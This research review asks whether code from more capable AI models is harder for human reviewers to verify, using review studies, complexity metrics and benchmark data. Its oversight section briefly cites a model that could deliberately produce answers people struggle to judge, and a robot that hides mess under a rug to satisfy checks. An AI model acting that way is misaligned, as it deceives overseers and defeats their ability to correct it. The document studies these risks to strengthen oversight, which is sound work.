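# Are the Outputs of More Capable AI Models Harder for Humans to Verify?

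## What it means for an output to be harder to verify

Verifying an output means deciding whether it is correct and fit for use. For software, that can mean reading the code, running tests on it, proving something about it, or a mix of these. The worry is that AI outputs become harder to verify as models become more capable, meaning that they do better on some set of tasks. Researchers usually measure capability by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, or by the share of a model's solutions that pass tests. Most of the evidence concerns software. Engineers have studied how people check each other's code for half a century, and AI now writes much of the new code at some companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of theirs, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield,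 2026).

### How a model's code reaches a reviewer

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and submits changes by itself. GitHub, a code-hosting site, offers one and describes how it works in *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. A developer gives the agent a task, such as fixing a reported bug. The agent starts a temporary computing environment, explores the code, edits it on a branch (a separate version of the code, where mistakes don't yet affect the main one) and runs the project's automated tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it into the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells the developer to check the pull request thoroughly. If the project requires approvals, approval from the developer who assigned the task doesn't count, so a second person must approve the change.

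The next step is code review. Reviewers read the changed lines and comment on them, the author revises, and the reviewers accept, reject or wait for another round, as Newman, Bird and colleagues describe in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Code review descends from the formal inspections that Fagan proposed at IBM in 1976, a staged process that could take up to three percent of a project's effort. The modern version is lighter, and Bacchelli and Bird described it as informal, tool-based and regular, a definition that *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) repeats.

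The stated purpose of code review is to find defects, though reviewers also want to improve the code, spread knowledge of it and share responsibility for it. They may be better at these other things than at finding defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that most review comments are style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent, and Czerwonka and colleagues' conclusion that reviews at Microsoft did not catch deep logic errors. The paper may emphasize these findings because they support its argument for replacing human inspection with agents. But both findings predate coding agents, so human reviewers were already missing defects before AI wrote any of the code.

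### Why oversight of AI depends on it

Human judgement also shapes the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. If raters cannot see a mistake in an answer, it gets the same reward as good work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as a fundamental limit of the method, since people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, warn of a worse case, in which a model could deliberately produce answers that people struggle to judge, and the feedback process breaks down.

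Researchers call the search for remedies scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker supervisors, human or AI, reliably judge the work of stronger systems. The term covers two different problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a shortage of time, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Someone who inspected the office for a few hours could judge the job well, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and it can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortage of skill. The supervised system may be better than its supervisors at most of what the task requires, and extra hours of inspection may not help. The paper proposes studying this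 with "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result.

Bodkin and colleagues think the shortage of time will become a problem long before AI output exceeds expert understanding, and they know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output. The usual proposal is to delegate some of the oversight to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects human oversight of every action of a powerful model to be too costly, and proposes leaving much of the judging to cheaper AI systems. It concedes that these will be less accurate and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

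### Three questions

"Is the work of better models harder to verify?" runs together at least three questions:

- Is the output for the same task harder to check when a stronger model produced it?
- Do stronger models take on tasks whose outputs are harder to check, whoever does them?
- Does the total flow of output outgrow the time that reviewers have?

On the same task, a stronger model's output could be harder or easier to verify than a weaker model's. If two models try to fix the same bug, the weaker model's patch might crash at once, while the stronger model's patch is tidy, passes the tests and fails only for users with an unusual setting. A reviewer would find the second flaw harder to catch. But the stronger model might just as easily write a shorter patch, add a useful test and explain its changes clearly, which would make the review easier. "Harder" can also mean either that a reviewer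 needs longer to reach a verdict or that the verdict is more often wrong.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Twelve hours of work takes longer to check than four minutes of work, whoever did it. If reviewers struggle to check the longer task, its size may be the whole reason, in which case a person's work on the same task would have been just as hard to check.

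The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company fairly warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub took in about one billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay by a software engineer, argues that review used to keep up without anyone planning for it because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, and that this is no longer the case. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on the same asymmetry, in which the cost of automation falls exponentially while the need for human time keeps the cost of verification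 high. They assume that verification stays costly and do not measure whether it does.

Developers report some of each burden. In the summer of 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company about what had changed since AI-assisted authoring arrived. Overly large changes had become more frequent for 60% of those who answered that item and less frequent for 13%. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. The split was narrower for subtly incorrect code, the item closest to the same-task question, with 40% reporting that the problem had worsened and 26% that it had improved. Even this result can't be attributed to the models' skill, because harder tasks would produce the same answer, as would authors who no longer read the code they submit.

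### A simple model of what gets through

A little arithmetic keeps these questions apart. Let *c* be the share of outputs that are correct. Let *m* be the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right. Let *a* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts; the rest are false rejections. Then wrong acceptances per output come to (1 − *c*)*m*, and the share of accepted work that is wrong is

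(1 − *c*)*m* / ((1 − *c*)*m* + *ca*).

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Weaker model, 100 outputs | Stronger model, 100 outputs | Stronger model, 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share, *c* | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong-acceptance rate, *m* | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correct outputs accepted, *a* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 18% | 7% | 7% |

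Whether the stronger model looks safer depends on which row of the table one uses. The reviewer is twice as likely to miss each of its errors, but an output the reviewer accepts has a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 18% for the weaker model. If the stronger model's speed triples the volume, 18 errors get through in total instead of 12. The percentage matters to someone who needs one answer, while the count matters to someone who runs a system that a single bad change can bring down.

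If *a* stays fixed, the more the ratio of wrong to correct outputs falls, the more *m* can rise before accepted work gets worse. When *c* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the ratio falls sixfold, and no rise in *m* can cancel that. Even a reviewer who approved every wrong output would leave only 11% of accepted work wrong. If *c* rises only to 0.7, accepted work gets worse once *m* passes 0.47.

A larger volume of outputs can also raise *m*, because reviewers have a fixed number of hours. Suppose they have time to read only 100 of the 300 outputs and accept the other 200 without reading them. They accept 6 wrong outputs among the 100 they read and all 20 wrong outputs among the rest, for a total of 26.

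The model's worst simplification is treating every error as equal. An error that is hard to see can also have large effects. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

### Why the wrong-acceptance rate does not stand still

There are several reasons to expect *m* to rise as *c* rises, even if the output is no more complex. If *m* were a fixed property of reviewers, a better model would just mean fewer errors for them to miss.

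One reason the wrong-acceptance rate, *m*, could rise with stronger models is that they may leave fewer defects in each faulty output. This can happen even if the miss rate, the share of an output's defects that a reviewer does not find, stays the same, because a reviewer who finds only one defect out of three will still send the work back. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of missing each defect, independently of the others. That reviewer will accept an output with three defects one time in eight, but an output with one defect one time in two.

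Reviewers may also, reasonably, spend less time checking a better model's outputs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who stops checking a draft once further checking would take more time than it is expected to save. In one worked example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. By the paper's formulas, a worker who knows that 10% of drafts are defective should check each for about 12 minutes and will miss about 8% of the defective ones. When the model improves and only 2% are defective, the worker should check for about 4 minutes and will miss 42%. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out with a defect. The better model therefore saves time without reducing the share of drafts that go out defective, until drafts are good enough that the worker should stop checking altogether. This share stays constant because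 of an assumption about how quickly searching finds defects, and it changes under other assumptions. A more robust result is that a worker who trusts the model too much finishes sooner and misses more defects.

People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The images came from the same set throughout, and only the proportions changed. Miss rates rose as cancerous cells became rarer. When these made up 10% of the images, the average student missed 51% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. The figure does not carry over to engineers reviewing code, because the people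 and the task are different, but it does show that *m* could plausibly double as errors become rare, as it does in the invented example.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that people who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not. A model's good record gives people reason to believe this.

### What each kind of evidence measures

Code metrics, such as length or the number of independent paths through a function, measure size and complexity, but they don't show whether people misjudge complex code more often. Benchmarks measure *c*, or as much of it as their tests can detect. An expert or a project's maintainers may apply a stricter standard and get a lower figure.

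Measuring *m* requires an experiment in which the researchers know which outputs are wrong. They should also measure *a*, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect *m* but is useless. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both by having experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings, so *m* was 0.56 and *a* was 0.90. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest.

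Project records offer plentiful data on volume, waiting times and the share of pull requests that get merged, but they are easy to over-interpret. The merge rate equals (1 − *c*)*m* + *ca*, so it depends on both the quality of the work and the leniency of the reviewer. In the invented example, it rises from 66% to 87% because the model improved. But a model stuck at *c* = 0.6 would also reach 87% if its reviewers became more lenient, with *m* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.95, and then 30 of every 100 outputs would be wrong and accepted. Records of review time and comments are also incomplete. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or a review by AI agents alone, but cautioned that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace. Surveys fill some of that gap by recording what developers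 believe has changed, though those beliefs may be wrong.

Few studies measure *m* while varying the capability of the model that did the work, but answering the same-task question requires that comparison. Researchers would have to give the same tasks to a weaker and a stronger model, establish independently which outputs are wrong, and have comparable reviewers judge the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Even then, the stronger model's failures would cluster on the hardest tasks, where anyone's errors are hard to spot. A fair comparison therefore has to use tasks that both models got wrong, and the number of such tasks shrinks as the stronger model improves.

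## What code metrics say about defects and about human understanding

Claims that newer models write more "complex" code usually rest on code metrics, because a program can compute them from the text of the code without reviewers. Engineers designed most of these metrics decades ago to find the parts of human-written code that were likely to fail or hard to maintain.

### The metrics, with a worked example

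The simplest metric is lines of code, though tools differ in which lines they count. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) uses logical lines, which leave out comments and formatting.

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. It is calculated from a graph of the code, with a node for each block of statements and an edge for each possible jump between blocks. A graph with *E* edges, *N* nodes and *P* separate components (one, for a single function) has a score of *E* − *N* + 2*P*. For most functions, this equals the number of decision points, such as ifs and loops, plus one. Testing every independent path through a function with a score of 4 takes four test cases. Many companies rewrite code that scores above a threshold such as 10, according to *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* (Hao, Hijazi and colleagues,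 2023).

Maurice Halstead's measures, from 1977, are calculated from counts of operators (such as + and =) and operands (variables and constants), not from control flow. The statement x = x + 1 has two distinct operators, each used once, and two distinct operands, used three times in total. Halstead's volume is the total number of uses times the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct operators and operands, here 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. His difficulty measure is half the number of distinct operators times the average number of uses per distinct operand, here 1 × 1.5 = 1.5.

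Cyclomatic complexity gives every branch the same weight, however hard it is to follow. The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to fix this. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes its rules. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop, a conditional or a run of logical operators, adds one point. A control structure inside another adds a further point for each level of nesting. Shorthand that makes code easier to read adds no points.

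Here is one function written in two ways. It decides whether a team can merge a pull request. The first version is flat:

```
def can_merge(pr):
    if not pr.tests_passed:
        return False
    if not pr.approved:
        return False
    if pr.has_conflicts:
        return False
    return True
```

The second is nested:

```
def can_merge(pr):
    if pr.tests_passed:
        if pr.approved:
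            if not pr.has_conflicts:
                return True
    return False
```

| | Flat | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 | 6 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

The two versions behave identically and need the same number of test cases, but the nested one has twice the cognitive complexity, even though it is shorter. With *n* conditions, both versions have a cyclomatic complexity of *n* + 1, while cognitive complexity is *n* for the flat version and *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for the nested one. With ten conditions, the flat version would therefore score 10 on cognitive complexity and the nested version 55.

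Cyclomatic complexity and cognitive complexity can rank code in opposite orders. In an example from Muñoz Barón and colleagues, a loop with an if inside it has a lower cyclomatic complexity than a switch statement with three branches, but a higher cognitive complexity. So whether one model's code is more complex than another's depends on the metric.

### Predicting defects, and the problem of size

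To build a defect prediction model, researchers take an old release of a project, compute metrics for every file or class, and label each one by whether anyone later found a fault in it. They then fit a statistical model, often a logistic regression, that estimates the probability of a fault from the metrics, and ideally test it on code they did not use to fit it. Most faults lie in a few of a system's components, so a team that can predict which ones will know where to aim its testing. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) reports that Nortel and Alcatel were already using such models by the late 1990s.

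By then, researchers regarded several metrics for object-oriented code as validated, because classes with high scores had more faults. (A class bundles data with the functions that act on it.) El Emam and colleagues pointed out that almost all of these studies had ignored the length of the class. A long class has more code that could contain faults, and it also tends to score higher on nearly every metric, so length might explain why classes with high scores had more faults.

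They tested this on 174 classes from a telecommunications system, counting a class as faulty if a failure in the field was traced to it. The table shows how much the odds of a fault multiply when a metric rises by one standard deviation, first with the metric alone in the model and then with length added.

| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplier, metric alone | Odds multiplier, length controlled |
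|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted count of methods | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods that a call to the class can trigger | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to the inherited ones | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Links to other classes | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

Each metric predicted faults on its own. When El Emam and colleagues controlled for length, none of the metrics was still significantly associated with faults, while each extra standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a fault by between 1.9 and 2.8. The pattern held when they also controlled for which developer had written the class.

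The paper appeared in a journal in 2001 and drew objections. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, argued that a confounder must come causally before what it confounds, and that size doesn't come before the other metrics. The objection has some merit, since a class may be long because its job is complicated, and controlling for length then removes part of the effect of complexity itself. Tahir and Xiao (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, looked for direct and indirect effects of size on seven metrics. They found that size consistently carried part of the effect for only one, the number of links to other classes.

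When El Emam and colleagues reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, several design metrics, such as the number of states a class can be in, still predicted defects after controlling for length. A sample of 174 classes is also too small to rule out that a metric with a correlation of 0.88 with length adds a little. But showing that a metric adds something requires including length in the comparison, and new metrics often fail this test. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) tested 52 candidate metrics on software that calls language models, and 42 had no signal beyond code size. One metric for prompts had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of words in the prompt. The best of the remaining metrics measured design choices, such as how often the code calls a model, and even these had correlations of 0.40 or less.

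### Predicting defects from changes

A reviewer of a pull request judges a change, and changes have metrics of their own. Churn is the number of lines added plus the number deleted. The entropy of a change measures how widely it is spread across files. If *pᵢ* is the share of the changed lines that fall in file *i*, the entropy is

−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

A 100-line change to one file has an entropy of 0. If the same 100 lines are split evenly across four files, the entropy is 2 bits. If 97 of them are in one file and one is in each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, because nearly all of the change is in one file.

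Ahmed Hassan's *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes* (2009) applied entropy to the change histories of six large open-source projects. Entropy predicted faults better than two standard predictors, the numbers of earlier modifications and earlier faults. Kamei and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), made predictions for individual changes, so that a team could get a warning as soon as a developer submitted one. To label past changes for such a model, researchers trace the lines repaired by a bug fix back to the change that introduced them. Across six open-source and five commercial projects, the models classified 68% of changes correctly and identified 64% of those that introduced defects. With 20% of the effort of inspecting everything, a team that used the models to choose which changes to inspect could find 35% of the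 defect-introducing changes, which is a useful improvement on picking changes at random but would still miss most of them.

These models were trained on changes written by people. Besides size and spread, their inputs include the author's experience, which has no obvious counterpart for a coding agent. An agent may also routinely make large, widely spread changes that a person would make only for unusual work. So the 2013 accuracy figures may not apply to agents' pull requests.

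Studies of AI-written code have so far mostly used benchmark problems. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) compared solutions that passed their tests with solutions that failed. The failed solutions from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were typically longer, in lines and in Halstead's count of symbols. But harder problems need longer solutions and also cause more failures, so complexity may not have caused these failures. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that the pattern depends on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, more models failed the tasks with higher complexity scores, and a single metric explained up to 32% of the variation in failure rates. On HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short problems, the metrics explained almost none of this variation.

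A failed test is also a poor stand-in for the defects that matter in review, because it exposes the fault before anyone has to read the code, whereas a reviewer has to find the faults in code that passes its tests. These benchmark studies therefore contain no information about the wrong-acceptance rate.

### Do the metrics track human difficulty?

A metric that adds little to fault prediction could still show where readers will struggle. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the reader's experience. The study used 50 Java methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten popular systems. The 63 participants, most of them bachelor's students, read up to eight methods each and could look things up on the web. For each method, they said whether they understood it. Those who said they did could no longer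 see the code and had to answer three questions about it, such as what an abbreviation meant or why the method called some other piece of code.

Scalabrino and colleagues tested 73 metrics after dropping near-duplicates. They found no correlation between 51 of these and any measure of understanding, and the strongest correlation for any metric was about 0.16. Combining metrics helped somewhat, but even the best models' predictions of a reader's score were off on average by about one question out of three.

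The choice of methods probably explains part of this. If all the methods are medium-length, length can't explain much of the difference in how hard they are to understand, and neither can a metric that mostly follows length. A 500-line method may well be harder to understand than a 50-line one. But reviewers often have to decide which of several medium-sized functions deserves a closer look, and the metrics were almost no help with that.

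The paper's closest measure of wrong acceptance is what it calls deceptiveness, where a reader claims to understand a method but gets at most one of the three questions right. This happened in about 20% of the evaluations. Readers claimed to understand the code in about 69%, so nearly three in ten of those claims were mistaken. Only two metrics correlated even weakly with deceptiveness, at 0.11 and 0.10. In follow-up interviews, five experienced developers read the most deceptive method. Three said they understood it, but one of them realised while describing it that he did not know why it contained a loop.

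Cognitive complexity has a better record. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten experiments, with 427 code snippets and about 24,000 evaluations, and correlated each snippet's score with measures of how well people understood it. Snippets with higher scores took people longer to understand (a correlation of 0.54) and got lower ratings for ease of understanding (−0.29). But the correlation with correct answers was only −0.13, and results in individual studies ranged from −0.52 to 0.57. The researchers attribute the weak correlation to readers compensating for difficult code by spending longer on it.

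The pooled correlations do not control for length, so part of the 0.54 may just mean that longer snippets take longer to read. Almost all the snippets were simple, and only two of the ten experiments included any that scored above 15, the default level at which SonarSource's tool warns that a function is too complex. Only one of the ten asked people to find a bug, and the data from it covered how long they took. The others had people work out a program's output, answer questions, fill in gaps or rate the code. The pooled data do not measure how often readers miss bugs in complex code.

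How well a code metric predicts human understanding may depend a good deal on the task. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and Whalley of students' answers in a programming exam. Cyclomatic complexity was related to how well the students traced a program's output by hand, but not to how well they explained its purpose in plain English. A code reviewer has to do both, since a change can run as written and still do the wrong thing.

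### Brain imaging

Some researchers have tried to directly measure the effort of reading code. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to show which brain regions are active. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) reports that Siegmund and colleagues ran the first fMRI study of people reading code, and that a later study found less activity in the relevant regions when the code contained familiar clues to its meaning. Such clues can make code easier to read without changing its cyclomatic complexity.

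In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 19 people as they read short code snippets and compared the results with 41 metrics. The metrics explained only some of the readers' mental effort. Text size drove attention, and vocabulary size (the number of different symbols to keep track of) burdened working memory. Peitek's dissertation, *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension* (2022), which includes this work, adds that people often misuse complexity metrics in practice.

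Hao and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through the scalps of 27 programmers as each tried to understand three programs, and took the readings as their reference for mental effort. Both cyclomatic complexity and SonarSource's cognitive complexity differed considerably from this reference, and often did not rise when effort did. One possible reason is saturation, which an earlier study observed. Once readers find code very complex, further complexity does not make it seem worse to them, but the metric keeps rising.

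Tracking readers' eye movements gives a much better measure of mental effort than code metrics do. *NRevisit* (2025) counted how often programmers' eyes returned to each region of the code, and the counts correlated with mental effort, as measured by EEG, at between 0.91 and 0.99. But this method requires someone to read the code first. Effort is also different from error, since a reviewer who works hard may catch a bug that another reviewer, who finds the code easy, skims past.

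### Difficulty for language models

If language models are to check code, it matters whether the same metrics also track how hard code is for them. In *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on repairing faulty programs, translating Python into C, and predicting a program's output. They sorted the programs into about ten groups and correlated each group's median score on a metric with the model's success rate, controlling for code length. In the table, a more negative number means a stronger tendency for the model to do worse on programs with higher scores.

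| Metric, with length controlled | Repair | Translation | Predicting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | not significant | −0.73 | −0.67 |
| Halstead difficulty | −0.93 | −0.70 | not significant |
| Maintainability index | not significant | not significant | −0.72 |
| Cognitive complexity | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| LM-CC (the paper's new metric) | −0.93 | −0.97 | −0.92 |

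None of the four older metrics correlates significantly with performance on all three tasks, but two of them do on two tasks. Xie and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the usual metrics have no reliable association with performance once length is controlled. The maintainability index, which combines several of the other metrics into a single score, has only one significant correlation, and it has the wrong sign, since a higher index normally means code that is easier to maintain. With only about ten groups, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.65 to be significant, so some of the blanks in the table could be moderate effects. Averaging over groups also makes correlations much stronger than they would be for individual programs.

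The new metric, LM-CC, uses a language model's uncertainty to divide code into units. A new unit begins wherever a block of code ends or the next symbol is hard for a smaller model to predict. The units form a hierarchy, and the score is a weighted sum of how deeply they are nested and how often they branch. Like cognitive complexity but unlike cyclomatic complexity, LM-CC distinguishes nested code from flat code. Xie and colleagues chose the weights using results from the same three tasks, which inflates the correlations.

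Their rewriting experiment is more persuasive. They had a model rewrite programs to lower LM-CC without lowering cyclomatic complexity, then compared performance on the original and rewritten versions. Success at repair rose from 13.4% to 16.2%, and at translation from 42.2% to 46.5%. Performance barely changed on output prediction, where the model was already nearly perfect.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the older metrics by training classifiers to predict, from conventional features of a program, whether a model would understand it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better classifiers averaged 0.63, and the features they relied on most often were related to length. As with human readers, the metrics therefore give no shortcut for deciding which code an AI reviewer can handle.

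### What follows from a higher score

Suppose a newer model's solutions to a fixed set of tasks have an average cyclomatic complexity of 12 per function, up from 8 for an older model. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so a tester who wants to cover them all now needs 50% more test cases. Whether the code also has more defects depends on more than this score. If the average function has grown from 40 lines to 60 and the number of defects per line has stayed the same, it will have 50% more defects. But a better model may make fewer mistakes per line. At two thirds of the old defect rate, the longer functions would have as many defects as the shorter ones.

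If the functions have not grown, the most likely effect is that the code takes longer to read, especially if cognitive complexity has risen too. How this changes the wrong-acceptance rate depends on whether reviewers can take the extra time. Readers in the pooled experiments seem to have kept their accuracy by slowing down. A reviewer with fixed hours and a growing queue of pull requests may be unable to do the same, in which case more complex code could well lead to more missed bugs.

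## How the size and complexity of AI-written code change from model to model

Researchers can test whether newer models write longer or more complex code by giving several models the same tasks and computing the same metrics on their code. Sonar, which introduced the cognitive complexity metric under its older name SonarSource, has done this for more than a dozen models since 2025. It sells SonarQube, a static analysis tool (one that inspects code without running it), so it profits if customers believe AI-written code needs a lot of checking. SonarQube applies the same fixed rules to every model's code, so the conflict of interest probably affects Sonar's commentary more than its numbers.

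### Sonar's claim about higher-scoring models

Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025) compared five models on 4,442 Java tasks. The last column of the table shows total cognitive complexity divided by length.

| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code | Total cognitive complexity | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 13,965 | 116 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 20,811 | 106 |
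| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 26,450 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 42,220 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 47,649 | 128 |

The more tests a model passed, the more code it wrote and the higher the total complexity of that code. Nearly all of the rise in total complexity came from the added length. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B, but its code was only 11% more complex per line.

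Sarkar wrote in Sonar's *New data on code quality* that as models perform better, their code tends to get longer and more complex, which puts a heavier burden on reviewers. But the same data included exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro passed 81.7% of the tests with short code of low cognitive complexity, while GPT-5.2 High wrote 974,379 lines and passed 80.7%. Sonar had already found that GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, wrote 32% more code than Claude Sonnet 4 and passed slightly fewer tests.

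Sonar also computes the pass rates only from the short problems of HumanEval and MBPP, which come with tests and make up about 550 of the tasks. The other 3,900 or so, about seven in eight, come from ComplexCodeEval, a set based on real open-source projects, and Sonar has no tests for them. It therefore measures how long and complex these solutions are, but not whether they work. If a model writes twice as much code for these tasks, the data don't show whether the extra code makes the solutions more thorough or is useless.

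### Complexity per line and complexity per task

For later models, Sonar usually publishes the number of lines and the complexity per thousand lines. Multiplying the two gives the total complexity of a model's solutions, shown in the last column below.

| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code | Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | Total cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.6% | 566,389 | 132.1 | 74,800 |
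| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5% | 336,283 | 171.2 | 57,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9% | 391,456 | 146.4 | 57,300 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.6% | 916,813 | 132.3 | 121,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 702,720 | 151.3 | 106,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 617,132 | 161.5 | 99,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 750,198 | 143.2 | 107,500 |

The first two rows are from Sarkar's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the next two from Sonar (2026), and the GPT rows from Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*.

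From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, complexity per line rose by 30%, but total complexity fell by 23% because the newer model wrote 40% less code. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, complexity per line fell by 10% while total complexity more than doubled. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions both times, someone could argue that Claude's code keeps getting harder to review by citing the per-line figure for Opus 4.7 and the total for Opus 5, or argue the opposite by citing the other two figures.

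Sonar's commentary leans towards the first of these. Sarkar writes that Opus 4.7's denser code and sparser comments make each task more work to review, even though it writes fewer lines. The sparser comments may well have that effect, but the code for the average task had become less complex. Sarkar's earlier write-up, *The intelligence paradox* (2026), reports a 50% jump in "cognitive computational complexity" between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The underlying figures, 4.13% and 6.20%, appear to be the share of maintainability warnings that concern complexity, not a measure of how complex the code is. Sonar's write-up of Opus 5 does explain the difference between per-line and absolute figures clearly, and warns that dividing by length makes a model look better if it writes more than the task needs.

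Complexity per task is usually a better guide to the work of review than complexity per line, because a reviewer has to accept or reject a whole solution. If a solution is twice as long as it needs to be, slightly simpler lines do little to reduce that work. The average solution had a cognitive complexity of about 17 with Opus 4.6, 13 with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and 27 with Opus 5. The per-line figure is still useful for a narrower purpose, such as estimating how quickly someone can read a file of a given length.

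The per-task figure can overstate the extra work, though. Some of the additional code may handle unusual inputs that a reviewer would otherwise have asked the author to handle. The code may also be better organised. Opus 5 wrote 122,650 functions, compared with 48,734 for Opus 4.8, and its functions were slightly shorter on average (7.5 lines, down from 8.0). Comments made up 10.5% of the lines, up from 6.9%. Each function should therefore be a little easier to read. But the average solution has 28 functions, up from 11, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. Cognitive complexity does not measure this work, because an ordinary call from one function to another adds no points.

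### How firm the trend is

Sonar has revised its pass rates without much explanation. Opus 4.6's pass rate was 82.38% in Sarkar's first write-up, 82.55% in the next one and 82.72% on the leaderboard of August 2026. Opus 4.7's rose from 82.52% to 83.66%. With 544 tested tasks, one percentage point is five or six tasks, so there's no good reason to rank Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 against each other. The increase to Opus 5 is larger, at about 31 more tasks solved.

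Measurements of size seem steadier. Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.5* reports 703,324 lines and a cognitive complexity of 151.8 per thousand lines for ten runs of that model. When Sonar analysed GPT-5.5 again for comparison with GPT-5.6, both figures were within half a percent of the originals. The 40% drop in length from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and the 134% rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 are far too large to be this kind of noise.

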